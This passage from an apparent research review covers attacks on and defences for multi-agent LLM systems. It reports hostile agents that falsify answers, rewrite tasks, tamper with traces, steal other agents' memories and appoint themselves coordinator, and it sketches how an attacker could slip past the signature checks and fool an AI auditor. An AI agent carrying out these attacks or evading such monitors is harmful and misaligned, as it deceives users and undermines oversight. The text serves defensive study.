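| B to C | The river is just below the bridge, and a dam is about to release water, so West City is out | Check the tunnel and choose |
| C to user | The tunnel is out too, so go to North Hill | None |

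The user picks agent A by comparing the skills the task needs with those that agents advertise in a register. A then chooses agent B, B chooses agent C, and C decides that the task is finished. Each message between agents also includes the user's original question.

Laws and colleagues tested teams of four agents on 20 puzzles, five times each, after the teams had practised on 20 others. Without an attacker, agents running OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol answered 91% correctly, and a run took about three steps. Agents running Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller model that anyone can download, answered 38% correctly. In each attack trial, one randomly chosen agent was hostile. It could send any message and delay or drop a task, but it could not alter the other agents or read messages between them.

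### Attacks on correctness

Suppose that B is the attacker. The table shows five ways it could make the group answer wrongly, and how often each worked. The percentages count only runs in which the task reached the attacker and the same group had answered correctly when it had no attacker.

| Attack | What B might do | GPT-6.1-Sol | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct falsification | Tell the user to go to West City | 100% | 100% |
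| Delegated falsification | Instruct C to answer "West City" | 86% | 91% |
| Intermediate falsification | Tell C that the dam will stay shut | 46% | 86% |
| Task rewriting | Change the question to which town has the best hotels | 100% | 100% |
| Trace tampering | Delete A's fact about the river | 43% | 56% |

When B told C to give a wrong answer, C sometimes noticed it was false and worked out the right one. Passing on false facts or leaving facts out worked less reliably with GPT-6.1-Sol, but it hides the attacker better because an honest agent delivers the wrong answer.

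With GPT-6.1-Sol, the task reached the agent that used direct falsification in 71% of runs, so the attack's 100% success rate means that it spoiled about 71% of the tasks the group would otherwise have solved. The Qwen results are harder to interpret, because a group that solves only 38% of the puzzles may well fail on a puzzle that it solved the first time, even with no attacker. Some of the 56% for trace tampering is probably ordinary failure.

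### Attacks on time and cost

B can also make the answer slow or expensive without changing it. It can forward every task to the least capable agent, or start an endless loop by sending the task to C with instructions to send it back. It can pad the question with long, useless text that every later agent has to process. Or it can name itself coordinator by adding to the user's question that all work must go through B and that only B may answer.

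Unlike the unplanned coordinator in the Hugging Face attack, B doesn't have to persuade other agents to accept its assignments, because its order appears to come from the user. A single edit therefore makes an attacker the coordinator of a group that was supposed to have none.

The table shows how many times larger the running time, input tokens and number of steps were than in runs without an attacker. The first figure in each cell is for GPT-6.1-Sol and the second for Qwen3.8-27B:

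| Attack | Running time | Input tokens | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forwarding to the weakest agent | 2.7 / 2.3 | 3.7 / 1.6 | 6.7 / 3.3 |
| Endless loop | 2.4 / 2.1 | 3.5 / 2.3 | 12.3 / 9.8 |
| Padding | 1.3 / 1.4 | 7.7 / 1.5 | 1.4 / 1.4 |
| Naming itself coordinator | 2.7 / 3.2 | 5.8 / 4.1 | 12.3 / 8.6 |

The largest increases in tokens (7.7 times) and in time (3.2 times) came from different attacks on different models. With GPT-6.1-Sol, padding raised the input from about 24,000 tokens to about 188,000. At the model's price of $2 per million input tokens, this raised the input cost per task from about 5 cents to about 38 cents. The 7.7-fold increase also depends partly on how much text the researchers chose to add, since an attacker can add as much as the model can read. They added less for Qwen, which had a lower limit in the test.

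These attacks also reduced accuracy with GPT-6.1-Sol, from 91% to between 74% and 84%. But with Qwen, forwarding to the weakest agent raised accuracy from 38% to 43%. Laws and colleagues suggest that the extra steps gave agents more chances to share their facts, though a difference of five runs in 100 could also be due to chance.

### Stealing memories

An agent's memory of past tasks may contain another client's information. In the contract search, it might hold prices from a different company's contracts. When the attacker asked another agent for its memories, the text it obtained was a 94% match for GPT-6.1-Sol and a 55% match for Qwen, compared with the memories the victim had looked up for the current task. These figures don't cover the other memories the victim had stored. Asking every agent in turn worked about equally well.

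GPT-6.1-Sol leaked only 1% of its system prompts, the standing instructions from its operator, while Qwen leaked 33%. Laws and colleagues think this is because OpenAI trains its models to refuse requests for the system prompt. GPT-6.1-Sol evidently leaks old tasks more readily, perhaps because a request for them looks like normal teamwork.

AgentNet's published code made even this request unnecessary, because it let each agent read its neighbours' memories when choosing where to send a task. Laws and colleagues switched this access off before their tests, and doing so made no measurable difference to accuracy.

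A user would have trouble noticing the theft, because with GPT-6.1-Sol the four attacks on confidential information left accuracy at 83 to 90% and lengthened the run by at most 30%.

### What each agent signs

If agent B signs its message to agent C, C can check that B wrote it. But the signature doesn't show what B received from agent A, so B could pass on an altered version of A's work. The defence, which Laws and colleagues call a verified execution trace, links each message to the one before it.

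The link is a hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from a text. Changing one character of the text changes the fingerprint, and there is no known practical way to find two texts with the same one. The user starts the record by signing the question, a deadline and a list of the agents allowed to take part. The agent at step $i$ then writes a message $m_i$ and signs its hash:

$$m_i = (\mathrm{ID},\ ts_i,\ i,\ D,\ A_i,\ A_{i+1},\ Q_c,\ Q_r,\ P,\ H(m_{i-1}))$$

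$$\sigma_i = \mathrm{Sign}_{sk_{A_i}}(H(m_i))$$

- $\mathrm{ID}$ is the task's number, $ts_i$ the time and $D$ the deadline.
- $A_i$ is the sender and $A_{i+1}$ the recipient.
- $Q_c$ is the result of the sender's own work, and $Q_r$ is the work left for the recipient.
- $P$ is the user's list of allowed agents.
- $H(m_{i-1})$ is the hash of the previous message.
- $\sigma_i$ is the signature, made with the sender's private key $sk_{A_i}$.

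Each agent passes on all the signed messages so far, so in the evacuation example the user ends up with the original signed question and a signed message from each of A, B and C. If B deletes the river from A's message, A's signature no longer matches, and B cannot create a new one without A's private key. B could instead leave out A's message and link its own directly to the user's. But the user addressed the question to A, so the record would show that the task went to A and the next message came from B.

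Before starting work, C checks B's signature, or preferably every signature and link in the record. It also checks that B addressed the message to C, that B is on the allowed list, and that the deadline and list match the user's signed originals. The deadline must not have passed, and C must not have already accepted the same step of this task. If any check fails, C rejects the message.

After the task, a verifier that the user trusts checks the whole record again, including whether each message's recipient wrote the next one and whether the timestamps are in order. The verifier can also ask the agents for their copies. If B sent two agents different versions of the same step, both versions carry B's signature, and together they prove that B cheated.

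Some failures could be the fault of either of two agents. When C rejects a message from B because a signature is wrong, B may have sent a bad message or C may be lying about what it received, so the verifier blames both. When a task never comes back, it blames the last known sender and the agent that should have received the task. Laws and colleagues suggest keeping a score over many tasks, so that a bad agent accumulates blame from failures involving several neighbours.

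### An auditor that always accuses someone

None of these checks catches B if it writes "the dam will stay shut" in its own message and signs it. Laws and colleagues used an AI auditor, running on GPT-6.1-Sol, to look for such lies. For each step, the auditor sees the task the agent received, the part it kept, its result and the part it passed on, as well as a step counter and the total running time. The researchers describe the three kinds of attack to the auditor in general terms, tell it that exactly one agent is hostile, and ask it to name that agent.

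Across all 13 attacks, the combined system identified the attacker in 98% of cases on average. The signature and hash checks detected four attacks while the task was still running: task rewriting, trace tampering, padding, and the attacker naming itself coordinator. All four changed text that someone else had signed. In these cases the system flagged two agents, one of them innocent. If that counts as half right, the average falls to 83%.

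The AI auditor handled the other nine attacks. It scored 99 or 100% on seven, 92% on forwarding to the weakest agent and 83% on false intermediate facts. On seven of the nine attacks, it averaged 96% when its instructions described a hostile agent, but only 64% when it was told to find which agent had made a mistake. When told to find a mistake, it caught the attacker only 14% of the time if the attacker asked a single agent for its memories, probably because stealing memories isn't a mistake in solving the puzzle. That rose to 78% if the attacker asked every agent in turn.

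Laws and colleagues give no false-alarm rate for the AI auditor. It has to name someone even when every agent is honest, so it can help find a culprit but can't determine whether there is one. They intend it for users who already suspect an attack, but a wrong answer doesn't always mean an attack, since honest groups running GPT-6.1-Sol got 9% of the puzzles wrong. Suppose an attacker spoils 10 tasks out of 1,000, and honest agents get 9% of the other 990 wrong, or about 89. A user who audits every wrong answer would then accuse an innocent agent about 89 times and a guilty one about ten times.

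Memory theft usually leaves the answer correct, so the user has no reason to call the auditor. Auditing every task would catch the thefts, but because the auditor must always name a culprit, it would also make a false accusation in every honest run. Allowing the auditor to answer "nobody" might solve this, but its accuracy would then need separate tests.

The attacks also weren't designed to evade the defence, since the audited records came from attacks on the unprotected system. An attacker that knew about the checks could leave the user's question untouched and put its padding, or its claim to be coordinator, in the "work left" part of its own message. The signatures and hashes would then be valid, and only the AI auditor could flag the message. The attacker could also hide instructions for the auditor in its message, which none of the 13 attacks did.

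### Longer routes and larger groups

With full checking, A checks one signature, B two and C three, six in total. A task with $n$ steps requires $n(n+1)/2$ checks. The endless loops with GPT-6.1-Sol averaged 36 steps, which would require 666 checks. The amount of text agents send each other grows similarly. Laws and colleagues nevertheless call the overhead negligible, because the models take far longer than the checks. An ordinary computer can check thousands of signatures in a second, while a three-step task took about 45 seconds. The AI auditor added about 3.3 seconds when the user called it.

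Messages get longer as the user allows more agents, even if only three do any work, because every message repeats the list of allowed agents. That list is short for four agents but would be long for 1,200. The agents could presumably send a hash of the list instead. The verifier may also have to ask every agent on the list for its copies of a message, including agents that did no work, to find a second version that someone has hidden.

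Long records are a bigger problem for the AI auditor than for the signature checks. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 184 failures of multi-agent systems and asked models to find the agent and step responsible. Their best method named the right agent 53.5% of the time. On the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, accuracy in finding the exact step fell to nearly zero. Reading a log once took about 17,000 tokens, while judging it step by step took about 88,000.

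Methods have improved only moderately since then. In *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) raised the accuracy of naming the responsible agent to 72.3% on the same failures by picking out suspicious steps for the model to read, but accuracy still tended to fall as records got longer. *DCFA* (2026) reports that very long or highly branching records also remain difficult for its method.

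These failures were honest mistakes, which can be harder to spot than a request for another agent's memories. The auditor in Laws and colleagues' tests caught every endless loop despite the long records, presumably because the repetition reveals the attacker. A subtle lie among 100 ordinary steps would be a harder test, but their typical runs had only three steps.

Records can stay short even in a larger group if every task stays within a small team. *PANDA* (Laws and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) describes a system that picks a small team for each task, and reports that the time needed to assemble a team stays constant up to a million agents. But that result measures only how fast teams form, and the system has no defence against a hostile team member. The attack and audit results come from groups of four.

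AgentNet itself would work poorly at that size. According to Laws and Nita-Rotaru, its agents all have to know one another at the start, and choosing among thousands of candidates at every step takes a lot of computation.

### When attackers cooperate or steal keys

The protocol's guarantees assume that hostile agents don't work together. Suppose A and C do. A sends the task to B, but also signs a second version of the same step addressed to C. C throws away B's warning about the dam and tells the user to go to West City. The user receives a record that runs straight from A to C, with valid signatures and links throughout. The verifier can detect this only by asking B for its copy, which would prove that A signed two versions but not that C received B's warning.

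The AI auditor names only one agent, so at least one of the two would go unblamed. Hostile agents that cooperate could also use the scoring system against honest members. If several of them each pretend that B sent them a faulty message, B accumulates blame from all of them.

The protocol also assumes that nobody can forge a message. A stolen key, like the one that agents took from OpenAI, would break this assumption, and anyone relying on the record would blame the key's owner for whatever the thief signed.

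Another assumption is that messages between honest agents always arrive on time. If C crashes or loses its connection, the task misses its deadline and the verifier blames B and C, although neither is hostile. PANDA, by two of the same researchers, treats crashes and lost connections as routine. A real system would have to allow for accidents before punishing anyone for a missed deadline.

### What signed records add to authentication

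Authentication lets C verify that B sent a message. The linked record also shows what B had received and where B sent the rest of the work. If the user gets a wrong answer from C, an investigator can see that the false statement about the dam first appeared in B's message. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) uses the term "agent nonrepudiation" for a record of this kind. Nobody can later dispute that a recorded action took place or who took it, and nobody can change its content or its position in the sequence.

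The record contains only what the agents chose to report, so B can read a web page or contact an outsider without mentioning it, although Laws and colleagues describe the record as covering every action in the system. Like a single signature, the record also can't show whether B planned a lie or obeyed hidden text. *VET Your Agent* (2025) proposes a further check, which links each output to evidence that it came from the agent's declared configuration. This check could expose an operator who secretly swaps the agent's software, but the declared software can still obey a hidden instruction.

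A signed record also does little to stop a member's own bad actions. It can stop C from using an altered message, but C then rejects the task and the user may get no answer, which might suit the attacker. If B writes and signs a false message, the user can trace it to B only after the harm is done.

Blaming an agent matters only if its operator faces a consequence. Laws and colleagues assume a public directory that links every key to an agent, but do not specify how agents get those identities. One researcher registered about 500,000 accounts on Moltbook. An operator who can create identities that easily can abandon an agent as soon as a verifier blames it and return under another name.

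## Group votes when some agents are hostile or fake

An operator who can return under a new name can also use fifty names at once, which matters most when a group decides by vote. If several agents read contract 57 and the group accepts whatever most of them report, the honest agents can outvote a liar without identifying it. In an orchestrated system, the orchestrator counts the votes of agents it created. The members of a swarm have to agree among themselves on who voted and how, and some may lie about that too.

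### Why three members can't cope with one traitor

Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, imagine a commander who sends two lieutenants an order to attack or retreat. Any one of the three may be a traitor. The loyal lieutenants must all do the same thing, and if the commander is loyal, they must obey the order. The lieutenants can compare what they received, but Lieutenant 1 can't tell these two situations apart:

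| Traitor | Commander tells Lieutenant 1 | Commander tells Lieutenant 2 | Lieutenant 2 tells Lieutenant 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lieutenant 2 | Attack | Attack | "He said retreat" |
| The commander | Attack | Retreat | "He said retreat" |

If Lieutenant 2 is the traitor, the commander is loyal and Lieutenant 1 has to obey the order to attack. If the commander is the traitor, Lieutenant 1 hears the same messages, so he attacks then too. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 has to obey the commander's order to retreat, so the two loyal lieutenants do opposite things.

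Adding a fourth general solves the problem. Each of the three lieutenants tells the other two what the commander told him, then follows the majority of the three reports he has. If one lieutenant lies, each loyal lieutenant still has two true reports and only one false one. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal and have the same three reports, so they make the same decision.

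The limit for larger groups follows from the case of three. Suppose 30 generals had a method that worked with 10 traitors among them. Three generals could then use it by each simulating ten. One traitor among the three would control ten of the thirty, so the method would still work. But no method works for three generals when one is a traitor, so none can work for 30 with 10 traitors. By the same argument, a group with $m$ traitors needs at least $3m+1$ members, so fewer than one third can be traitors. The limit applies to any members that exchange messages, including robots.

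Checking the sender's identity doesn't remove the limit in this puzzle, because every general already knows who sent him each message. Lieutenant 2 still can't prove to Lieutenant 1 what the commander told him. A shared board makes it harder to tell different members different things, because everyone reads the same entry. But one agent may read an entry before it changes and another may read it afterward, and whoever runs the board can show them different versions.

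### What signatures change

A lieutenant can pass on a signed order as proof of what the commander told him. If the commander signs "attack" for one lieutenant and "retreat" for the other, the lieutenants can exchange orders, see his signature on both, and know that he is the traitor. Both then follow a default agreed beforehand, such as retreating. Lamport and colleagues show that if nobody can forge signatures, the loyal generals can agree no matter how many traitors there are.

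However, the honest agents agree only on what each member said. If 60 of 100 agents are hostile, the other 40 can establish exactly how everyone voted, and the hostile agents still win. Honest agents who all give the same answer are sure to win a yes-or-no vote only if they are a majority.

The result for signed messages also requires a known maximum delay and clocks that roughly agree, so that a lieutenant knows when to stop waiting. If a message takes at most 30 seconds to write and deliver, and clocks differ by at most one second, a lieutenant has to wait up to 93 seconds for an order that has passed through three signers. Choosing a maximum delay is harder with AI agents because one may answer in two seconds and another in ten minutes.

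Without a known maximum message delay, the limit of one third applies again, even with signatures. Suppose 10 of 30 agents are hostile. The group can't wait for more than 20 votes, because the hostile agents may never vote. Two parts of the group could then each collect 20 votes for opposite decisions, with as few as 10 agents voting in both. If those 10 are the hostile ones, they can sign both ways, and each part will treat its own decision as final. With 31 agents, 10 of them still hostile, each part waits for 21 votes. At least 11 agents would then have to vote in both, and at least one of them is honest and won't vote both ways.

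### The cost of everyone talking to everyone

Agreement takes many messages because members have to check what the others heard. In the method of Lamport and colleagues, the last and largest round requires up to

$$(n-1)(n-2)\cdots(n-m-1)$$

messages for $n$ generals and $m$ traitors. That is 6 messages for four generals with one traitor, 120 for seven with two, and 3,024 for ten with three. For 100 generals with 33 traitors, it is about $10^{65}$. These figures cover one commander's order, whereas in a vote every member has something to send.

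Generals can combine messages, and later protocols need far fewer. But one round in which every member writes to every other still takes $n(n-1)$ messages, or 90 for ten agents and about 1.4 million for 1,200. If each message is 100 tokens long and a model has to read it, a round among 1,200 agents uses about 144 million tokens, which costs about $288 at GPT-6.1-Sol's price of $2 per million. An ordinary program can count simple votes for almost nothing, so the expense comes mainly from debate.

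A vote needs only a few messages per member if a leader collects the votes and announces the result, but the group then depends on its leader again. If the leader is hostile and its proposal fails, the group has to choose another leader and start over.

### Choosing the best answer without a leader

*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) describes a system without a leader. Worker agents each write an answer to the same question. Evaluator agents then score every answer from 0 to 20 on five criteria, such as logic and factual accuracy, and send one another their scores. Each evaluator combines all the scores by taking the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the evaluators' scores. A few extreme scores move this point much less than an average. The system selects the answer with the highest combined score.

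On 100 difficult multiple-choice questions, with up to nine workers, the system chose the right answer 71 times. Without running either system, Jo and Park estimate 64 right answers if a leader's answer needs two thirds of the votes, and 50 if it needs a majority. They assumed that a majority would accept the middle-ranked answer, and that two thirds would accept one about a third of the way down the ranking. The comparison mainly shows that the evaluators' favourite answer was better than their middling ones. Jo and Park don't report how many agents, if any, were hostile in this test.

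The workers ran on small open models and the evaluators on much stronger ones, including Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3. Some of the 71 correct answers may be due to the evaluators' stronger models rather than the way the system combines scores. A fair test would also record how many questions one evaluator could answer alone.

Jo and Park tested hostile evaluators on a single question. Eight evaluators were honest, and the hostile ones gave full marks to one bad answer and zero to all the others. The system chose a correct answer with up to six hostile evaluators out of 14, or 43%. This is above the Byzantine limit of one third, which doesn't apply here because Jo and Park assume signed messages and a known maximum delay.

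The bad answer won when seven of the fifteen evaluators were hostile, even though the honest ones were a majority. The hostile evaluators all gave identical scores, while the honest ones disagreed about how good each answer was, and seven identical scores can outweigh eight that vary. The bad answer was easy to recognise because the researchers had inserted advertisements and changed numbers at random. A plausible wrong answer would probably have received higher scores from the honest evaluators and needed fewer hostile ones to win.

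In a simulation, the leaderless system took about 221 seconds to agree regardless of how many agents were hostile. The systems with a leader took longer with each hostile leader, but this result assumes the worst case, in which the group picks one hostile leader after another.

### AI agents are poor at agreeing on a number

Byzantine theory assumes that honest members follow the method exactly, but AI agents don't always. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, asked groups of 4 to 16 agents to agree on a whole number between 0 and 50. Each agent started with a random number and had no reason to prefer any result. Every round, the agents announced their numbers and reasons, then voted on whether to stop.

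With no hostile agents, only 41.6% of 600 runs ended in valid agreement within 50 rounds. The rate fell from 46.6% for groups of four to 33.3% for groups of 16. The model mattered more than the group size. Qwen3-14B succeeded in 67.4% of runs and the smaller Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. Telling the agents that some members might be hostile, even though none were hostile, reduced Qwen3-14B's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%.

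Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four hostile agents to eight honest ones. Success fell further, mostly because the group ran out of time and rarely because it agreed on a bad number. This happened even though the hostile agents had to send everyone the same message and so couldn't use the traitorous commander's trick. An attacker that wants to block a decision, such as a warning about a contract, can succeed just by preventing agreement.

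A simple program can correct much of this weakness. Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, gave a similar task to 15 honest agents running on Llama-3.2-3B, a very small model, and added hostile agents that pushed the group towards very high or very low numbers. In some runs, a program removed the six highest and six lowest numbers before each honest agent saw the list. The table shows how often all the honest agents ended on the same number, in ten trials per case:

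| Hostile agents | Share of group | No filter | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| 2 | 12% | 30% | 100% |
| 4 | 21% | 20% | 100% |

The filter works even when it removes more numbers than there are hostile agents, so the group only needs to know the maximum number of hostile agents. But the hostile agents didn't know about the filter, and they proposed the kind of extreme numbers it removes. Anand and Pappas note that an attacker could evade it by proposing numbers within the range that honest agents propose. A program also can't sort written findings about contracts from lowest to highest, so this method suits prices and dates better than arguments.

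Agreement on facts is harder still. *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026) tested groups of four agents in which each agent saw only part of the evidence. Over 360 runs, it compared honest groups with groups in which one member lied, counting only the votes of the other three. The lies led those three away from the truth, and about 85% of the final gap between the honest and deceived groups had appeared after the first exchange of messages. Byzantine theory permits one traitor among four, but it guarantees only that the honest members can agree on what the liar said, and they may still believe it.

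### Five agents with one opinion

A vote can fail even if every agent is honest. Suppose five agents each answer a yes-or-no question about contract 57, and each is wrong 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only when at least three of them err:

$$10(0.2)^3(0.8)^2 + 5(0.2)^4(0.8) + (0.2)^5 \approx 0.058$$

If five agents are each wrong 20% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote is wrong about 5.8% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, the majority is still wrong 20% of the time, so paying for four extra agents doesn't improve accuracy.

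Real groups probably fall somewhere between these extremes. In the middle column below, the agents all give the same answer to half the questions and answer the other half independently:

| Number of agents | Independent errors | Half the questions shared | All errors shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 12.9% | 20% |
| 25 | 0.04% | 10.0% | 20% |

Adding agents reduces only the independent errors. In the middle column, the error rate never falls below 10%, even with 1,200 agents.

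Agents built on the same model share its training, so they are likely to misread the same unusual clause. According to Yang and colleagues, shared prompts and sources have a similar effect, so agreement can make the evidence look stronger than it is. They don't measure how strongly real agents' errors are correlated, which probably varies with the task. Using different models helps only where they make different mistakes. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face shared a false belief about the scorer, so a vote among them would only have confirmed it.

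Honest mistakes also make an attack easier. If one hostile agent among the five always votes for the wrong answer, the majority is wrong whenever at least two of the four honest agents err. That happens 18% of the time if their errors are independent, so the hostile agent removes nearly all the benefit of the vote. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) therefore treats weak agents as faulty in its tests, even though they aren't hostile.

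Agents that share a model can also share a weakness to attack. A hidden instruction in contract 57 that fools one agent will probably fool others on the same model. A group with no hostile members can then become almost entirely hostile without any new agent joining.

### When every statement is true

Agents can also share an error because they read the same misleading evidence. In *Lying with Truths*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated a social network on which colluding accounts promoted false rumours about real news events using only true posts. For each rumour, five agents read the posts separately and judged what had happened. The researchers repeated this with 14 models, most of them from 2024 and 2025.

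Agents using OpenAI and Anthropic models accepted the false story in 74.4% of cases on average, and agents using open models did so in 70.6%. Claude 4.5 Haiku accepted it least often, at 42%, and the much older Claude 3 Haiku most often, at 92%. Asking two of the open models to reason step by step made them slightly more likely to accept the story, perhaps because they looked harder for connections between unrelated facts. The main results don't show how often the models would have accepted the story without the colluding accounts, so the attack may not have caused all of these errors.

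Hu and colleagues then tried to catch the error with a majority vote among the agents, and with an AI judge that could see both the original posts and the agents' reports. The judge did slightly better, but deception rates still exceeded 60%. The five agents had not influenced one another, but they had all read the same selection of posts, so their votes weren't independent evidence.

Checking each statement can't catch this attack, because every statement is true. Signatures don't catch it either, though they might reveal that many of the posts came from one source. Hu and colleagues suggest treating unusually strong agreement as a warning sign, but didn't test the idea. It could cause many false alarms, since honest agents also agree when the answer is obvious.

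### One party with fifty names

All these limits depend on counting the members. Suppose a group has $h$ honest agents and an attacker adds $s$ false identities. The attacker reaches one third of the group when

$$\frac{s}{h+s} = \frac{1}{3}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad s = \frac{h}{2}.$$

Against 100 honest agents, an attacker needs 50 false identities to control one third of the group and 101 to control a majority. An owner with 88 agents, the average per owner on Moltbook, could control one third of a group with 176 honest members.

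*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) argues that a large group can't stop one attacker from posing as many members unless it has a trusted authority. Without one, each member can rely only on its own tests or on the word of other members.

A member can test whether two strangers are separate agents by giving each a task that one computer couldn't do twice in the time allowed, such as a hard numerical puzzle. But the puzzle has to be easy enough for the weakest honest member, so an attacker with 50 times that member's computing power can solve 50 puzzles in the same time and pass as 50 members. The group also has to test everyone at once, because an attacker tested under one name at a time can reuse the same computer for each name.

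The members can instead accept any newcomer that, say, five existing members vouch for. Once an attacker has five accepted identities, it can use them to vouch for as many more as it likes. Even an attacker with a single weak computer can exploit this rule if members run their tests at different times. It can divide 100 honest members into 20 sets of five and present a different identity to each set, so that each of its 20 identities has five honest members vouching for it.

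Douceur concludes that these tests work only if everyone has nearly the same resources and the whole group tests all newcomers at the same time, which he considers unrealistic in a large system. In a swarm of AI agents, one member may run on a laptop and another in a data centre.

### What it costs to keep false identities out

According to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, the remedy that researchers suggest most often is a trusted authority that gives each party exactly one certificate. The survey also points out that Douceur never explains how the authority could make sure of this. Each of the usual remedies makes false identities harder to obtain, but honest users pay for it too:

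| Remedy | How it works | Cost to honest users | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry fee | Every new identity pays | Each new agent costs money, even one that runs for a minute | A rich attacker can pay |
| Stake | Every identity leaves a deposit and loses it for proven cheating | Money they can't use, and a loss if someone hijacks their agent | A false finding is hard to prove deliberate |
| Vouching | Existing members approve newcomers | Delay, and exclusion of people without contacts | Accepted attackers approve one another |
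| Limit per verified owner | An authority checks who the owner is and limits that owner's agents or votes | Loss of privacy, paperwork, and fewer agents for large users | An attacker can buy or borrow verified identities |

A flat fee costs honest users more in total than it costs the attacker. At $1 per identity, an attacker pays $50 for enough fake agents to make up one third of the group, while the 100 honest agents pay $100. The fee deters the attacker only if the attacker expects to gain less than $50 from influencing the vote. For a decision about a supplier's prices, the gain could easily be thousands of times larger.

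A stake costs less over time because honest users get it back, and signatures make some cheating easy to prove, such as signing two conflicting votes. A group can weight votes by the size of the stake, so that splitting one stake among 50 names adds no influence, but the richest member then has the most votes. Jo and Park describe an earlier system that weights votes by reputation instead. That favours established members over newcomers, and a patient attacker can behave well until its votes count for more.

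Giving each verified owner one vote, however many agents it runs, seems the most promising way to protect group votes. A company could then run 300 agents but cast only one vote. This would also remove some of the correlated errors, since agents with the same owner often run the same model. An attacker that wanted 50 votes would need 50 verified people or companies, and creating more keys wouldn't help. The swarm would have to trust whoever verifies the owners, but that authority wouldn't need to assign work or read messages.

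## Robot swarms and the checking of thousands of devices at once

Builders of robot swarms dealt with false and hostile members years before builders of AI agents did, and with much weaker hardware. A small robot or sensor may have an 8 MHz processor, hundreds of times slower than a laptop's. Its radio link can drop when it moves behind a wall. Someone can pick it up, open it, read the secret keys in its memory and put it back. The resulting defences either check every device's software or rely on a robot's physical body.

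### Checking a swarm through its neighbours

In attestation, a device gives another party evidence of which software it is running. In a typical check, a verifier sends the device a random number. A protected part of the device computes a hash of the installed software and returns both the hash and the random number, authenticated with a secret key. The verifier compares the hash with that of the approved software. The random number prevents the device from reusing an old answer, and malware can't fake a new one unless it can alter the protected part or read the key.

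Checking a million devices one at a time would be slow. *SEDA* (Asokan, Brasser and colleagues, 2015) presents the first scheme that checks a whole swarm together. A swarm here is a large, self-organising network in which each device can reach only its direct neighbours, so the term covers factory sensors as well as robots.

The operator first gives every device a key pair and a certificate that states the hash of its approved software. When a device joins, it exchanges certificates with its neighbours, so they know what software it should be running. Each pair of neighbours also agrees on a secret key, which they use to compute message authentication codes. These short check values prove that a message came from a holder of the key, and they take much less computation than signatures.

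The check then runs in five steps:

1. The verifier sends a random number to any one device, which becomes the root of a tree.
2. The root passes the request to its neighbours, which pass it to theirs. Each device treats the first neighbour it hears from as its parent, and takes part only once.
3. The devices at the bottom measure their software and report to their parents.
4. Each parent checks its children's measurements. It sends its own parent the number of devices below it and the number that passed, along with its own measurement.
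5. The root signs the totals and its own measurement and sends them to the verifier.

Suppose drone 1 is the root of a swarm of eight. Drones 2 and 3 are below it, 4 and 5 are below 2, 6 and 7 are below 3, and 8 is below 4. If drone 5 is infected, drone 2 detects the wrong measurement and reports that two of the three drones below it passed. Drone 3 reports two out of two. Drone 1 checks drones 2 and 3, adds those results to their reports, and signs a total of six out of seven. The verifier rejects the swarm because it requires all seven to pass, but the total doesn't show which drone failed. An extended version can include the failed drone's name, which makes the messages longer.

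### Why a million devices take only twice as long as a thousand

Devices at the same level of the tree work at the same time, so the waiting time depends on the number of levels. In a binary tree, where each device has two children, twenty levels hold $2^{20}-1 = 1{,}048{,}575$ devices. For a full binary tree with $d$ levels below the root, the computing part of Asokan and colleagues' time formula becomes:

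$$t \approx (2+7d)\,t_{\text{code}} + (d+1)\,t_{\text{random}}$$

Here $t_{\text{code}}$ is the time to compute or check one authentication code, and $t_{\text{random}}$ is the time to generate a random number. On SMART, the slower of the two chip designs they used, these take 48 and 160 milliseconds. Each extra level therefore adds about half a second and doubles the size of the swarm. The table applies the formula and the paper's timings for each device, leaving out radio delays and the root's signature:

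| Devices | Levels | Time until the result | Computing time added up over all devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 4 | 1.7 seconds | 5 seconds |
| 1,023 | 10 | 4.7 seconds | 6 minutes |
| 1,048,575 | 20 | 9.7 seconds | 103 hours |

The waiting time doubles from the second row to the third, while the total work grows a thousandfold. Each device still computes for only about a third of a second, which matters if it runs on a battery.

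Asokan and colleagues simulated swarms of 10 to 1,000,000 devices. According to the longer version of their paper, *SEDA Scalable Embedded Device Attestation*, checking a tree of any simulated size took at most 25 seconds on SMART and 1.6 seconds on TrustLite, a faster design. Both versions also give 56.9 seconds for the root's signature on SMART, which is longer than the whole simulated check, so one of the figures must be wrong.

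The advantage depends on the tree. In a star, where one device checks all the others, checking would take about a quarter of a second per device, or three days for a million.

The verifier can save more work by checking a random sample. Asokan and colleagues calculate that in swarms of more than 100,000 devices, a sample of about 9% is enough to estimate the infected share to within one percentage point at 95% confidence. But if only one device is infected, a 9% sample has a 91% chance of missing it, and one infected agent was enough to start the Agent Smith outbreak.

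No one has tested these schemes on a million real devices. *Swarm-Net* (2024), which checks for altered software by analysing the contents of each device's working memory, used physical swarms of four and six devices.

### Captured and moving devices

SEDA assumes that an attacker can change a device's software but can't open the device. An attacker who does open drone 2 and extract its keys can forge the results for it and for drones 4, 5 and 8 below it. In a binary tree of a million devices, one captured device just below the root could falsely report that half the swarm had passed. Asokan and colleagues suggest that each device's parent and grandparent should both check it, which works unless an attacker captures two neighbours.

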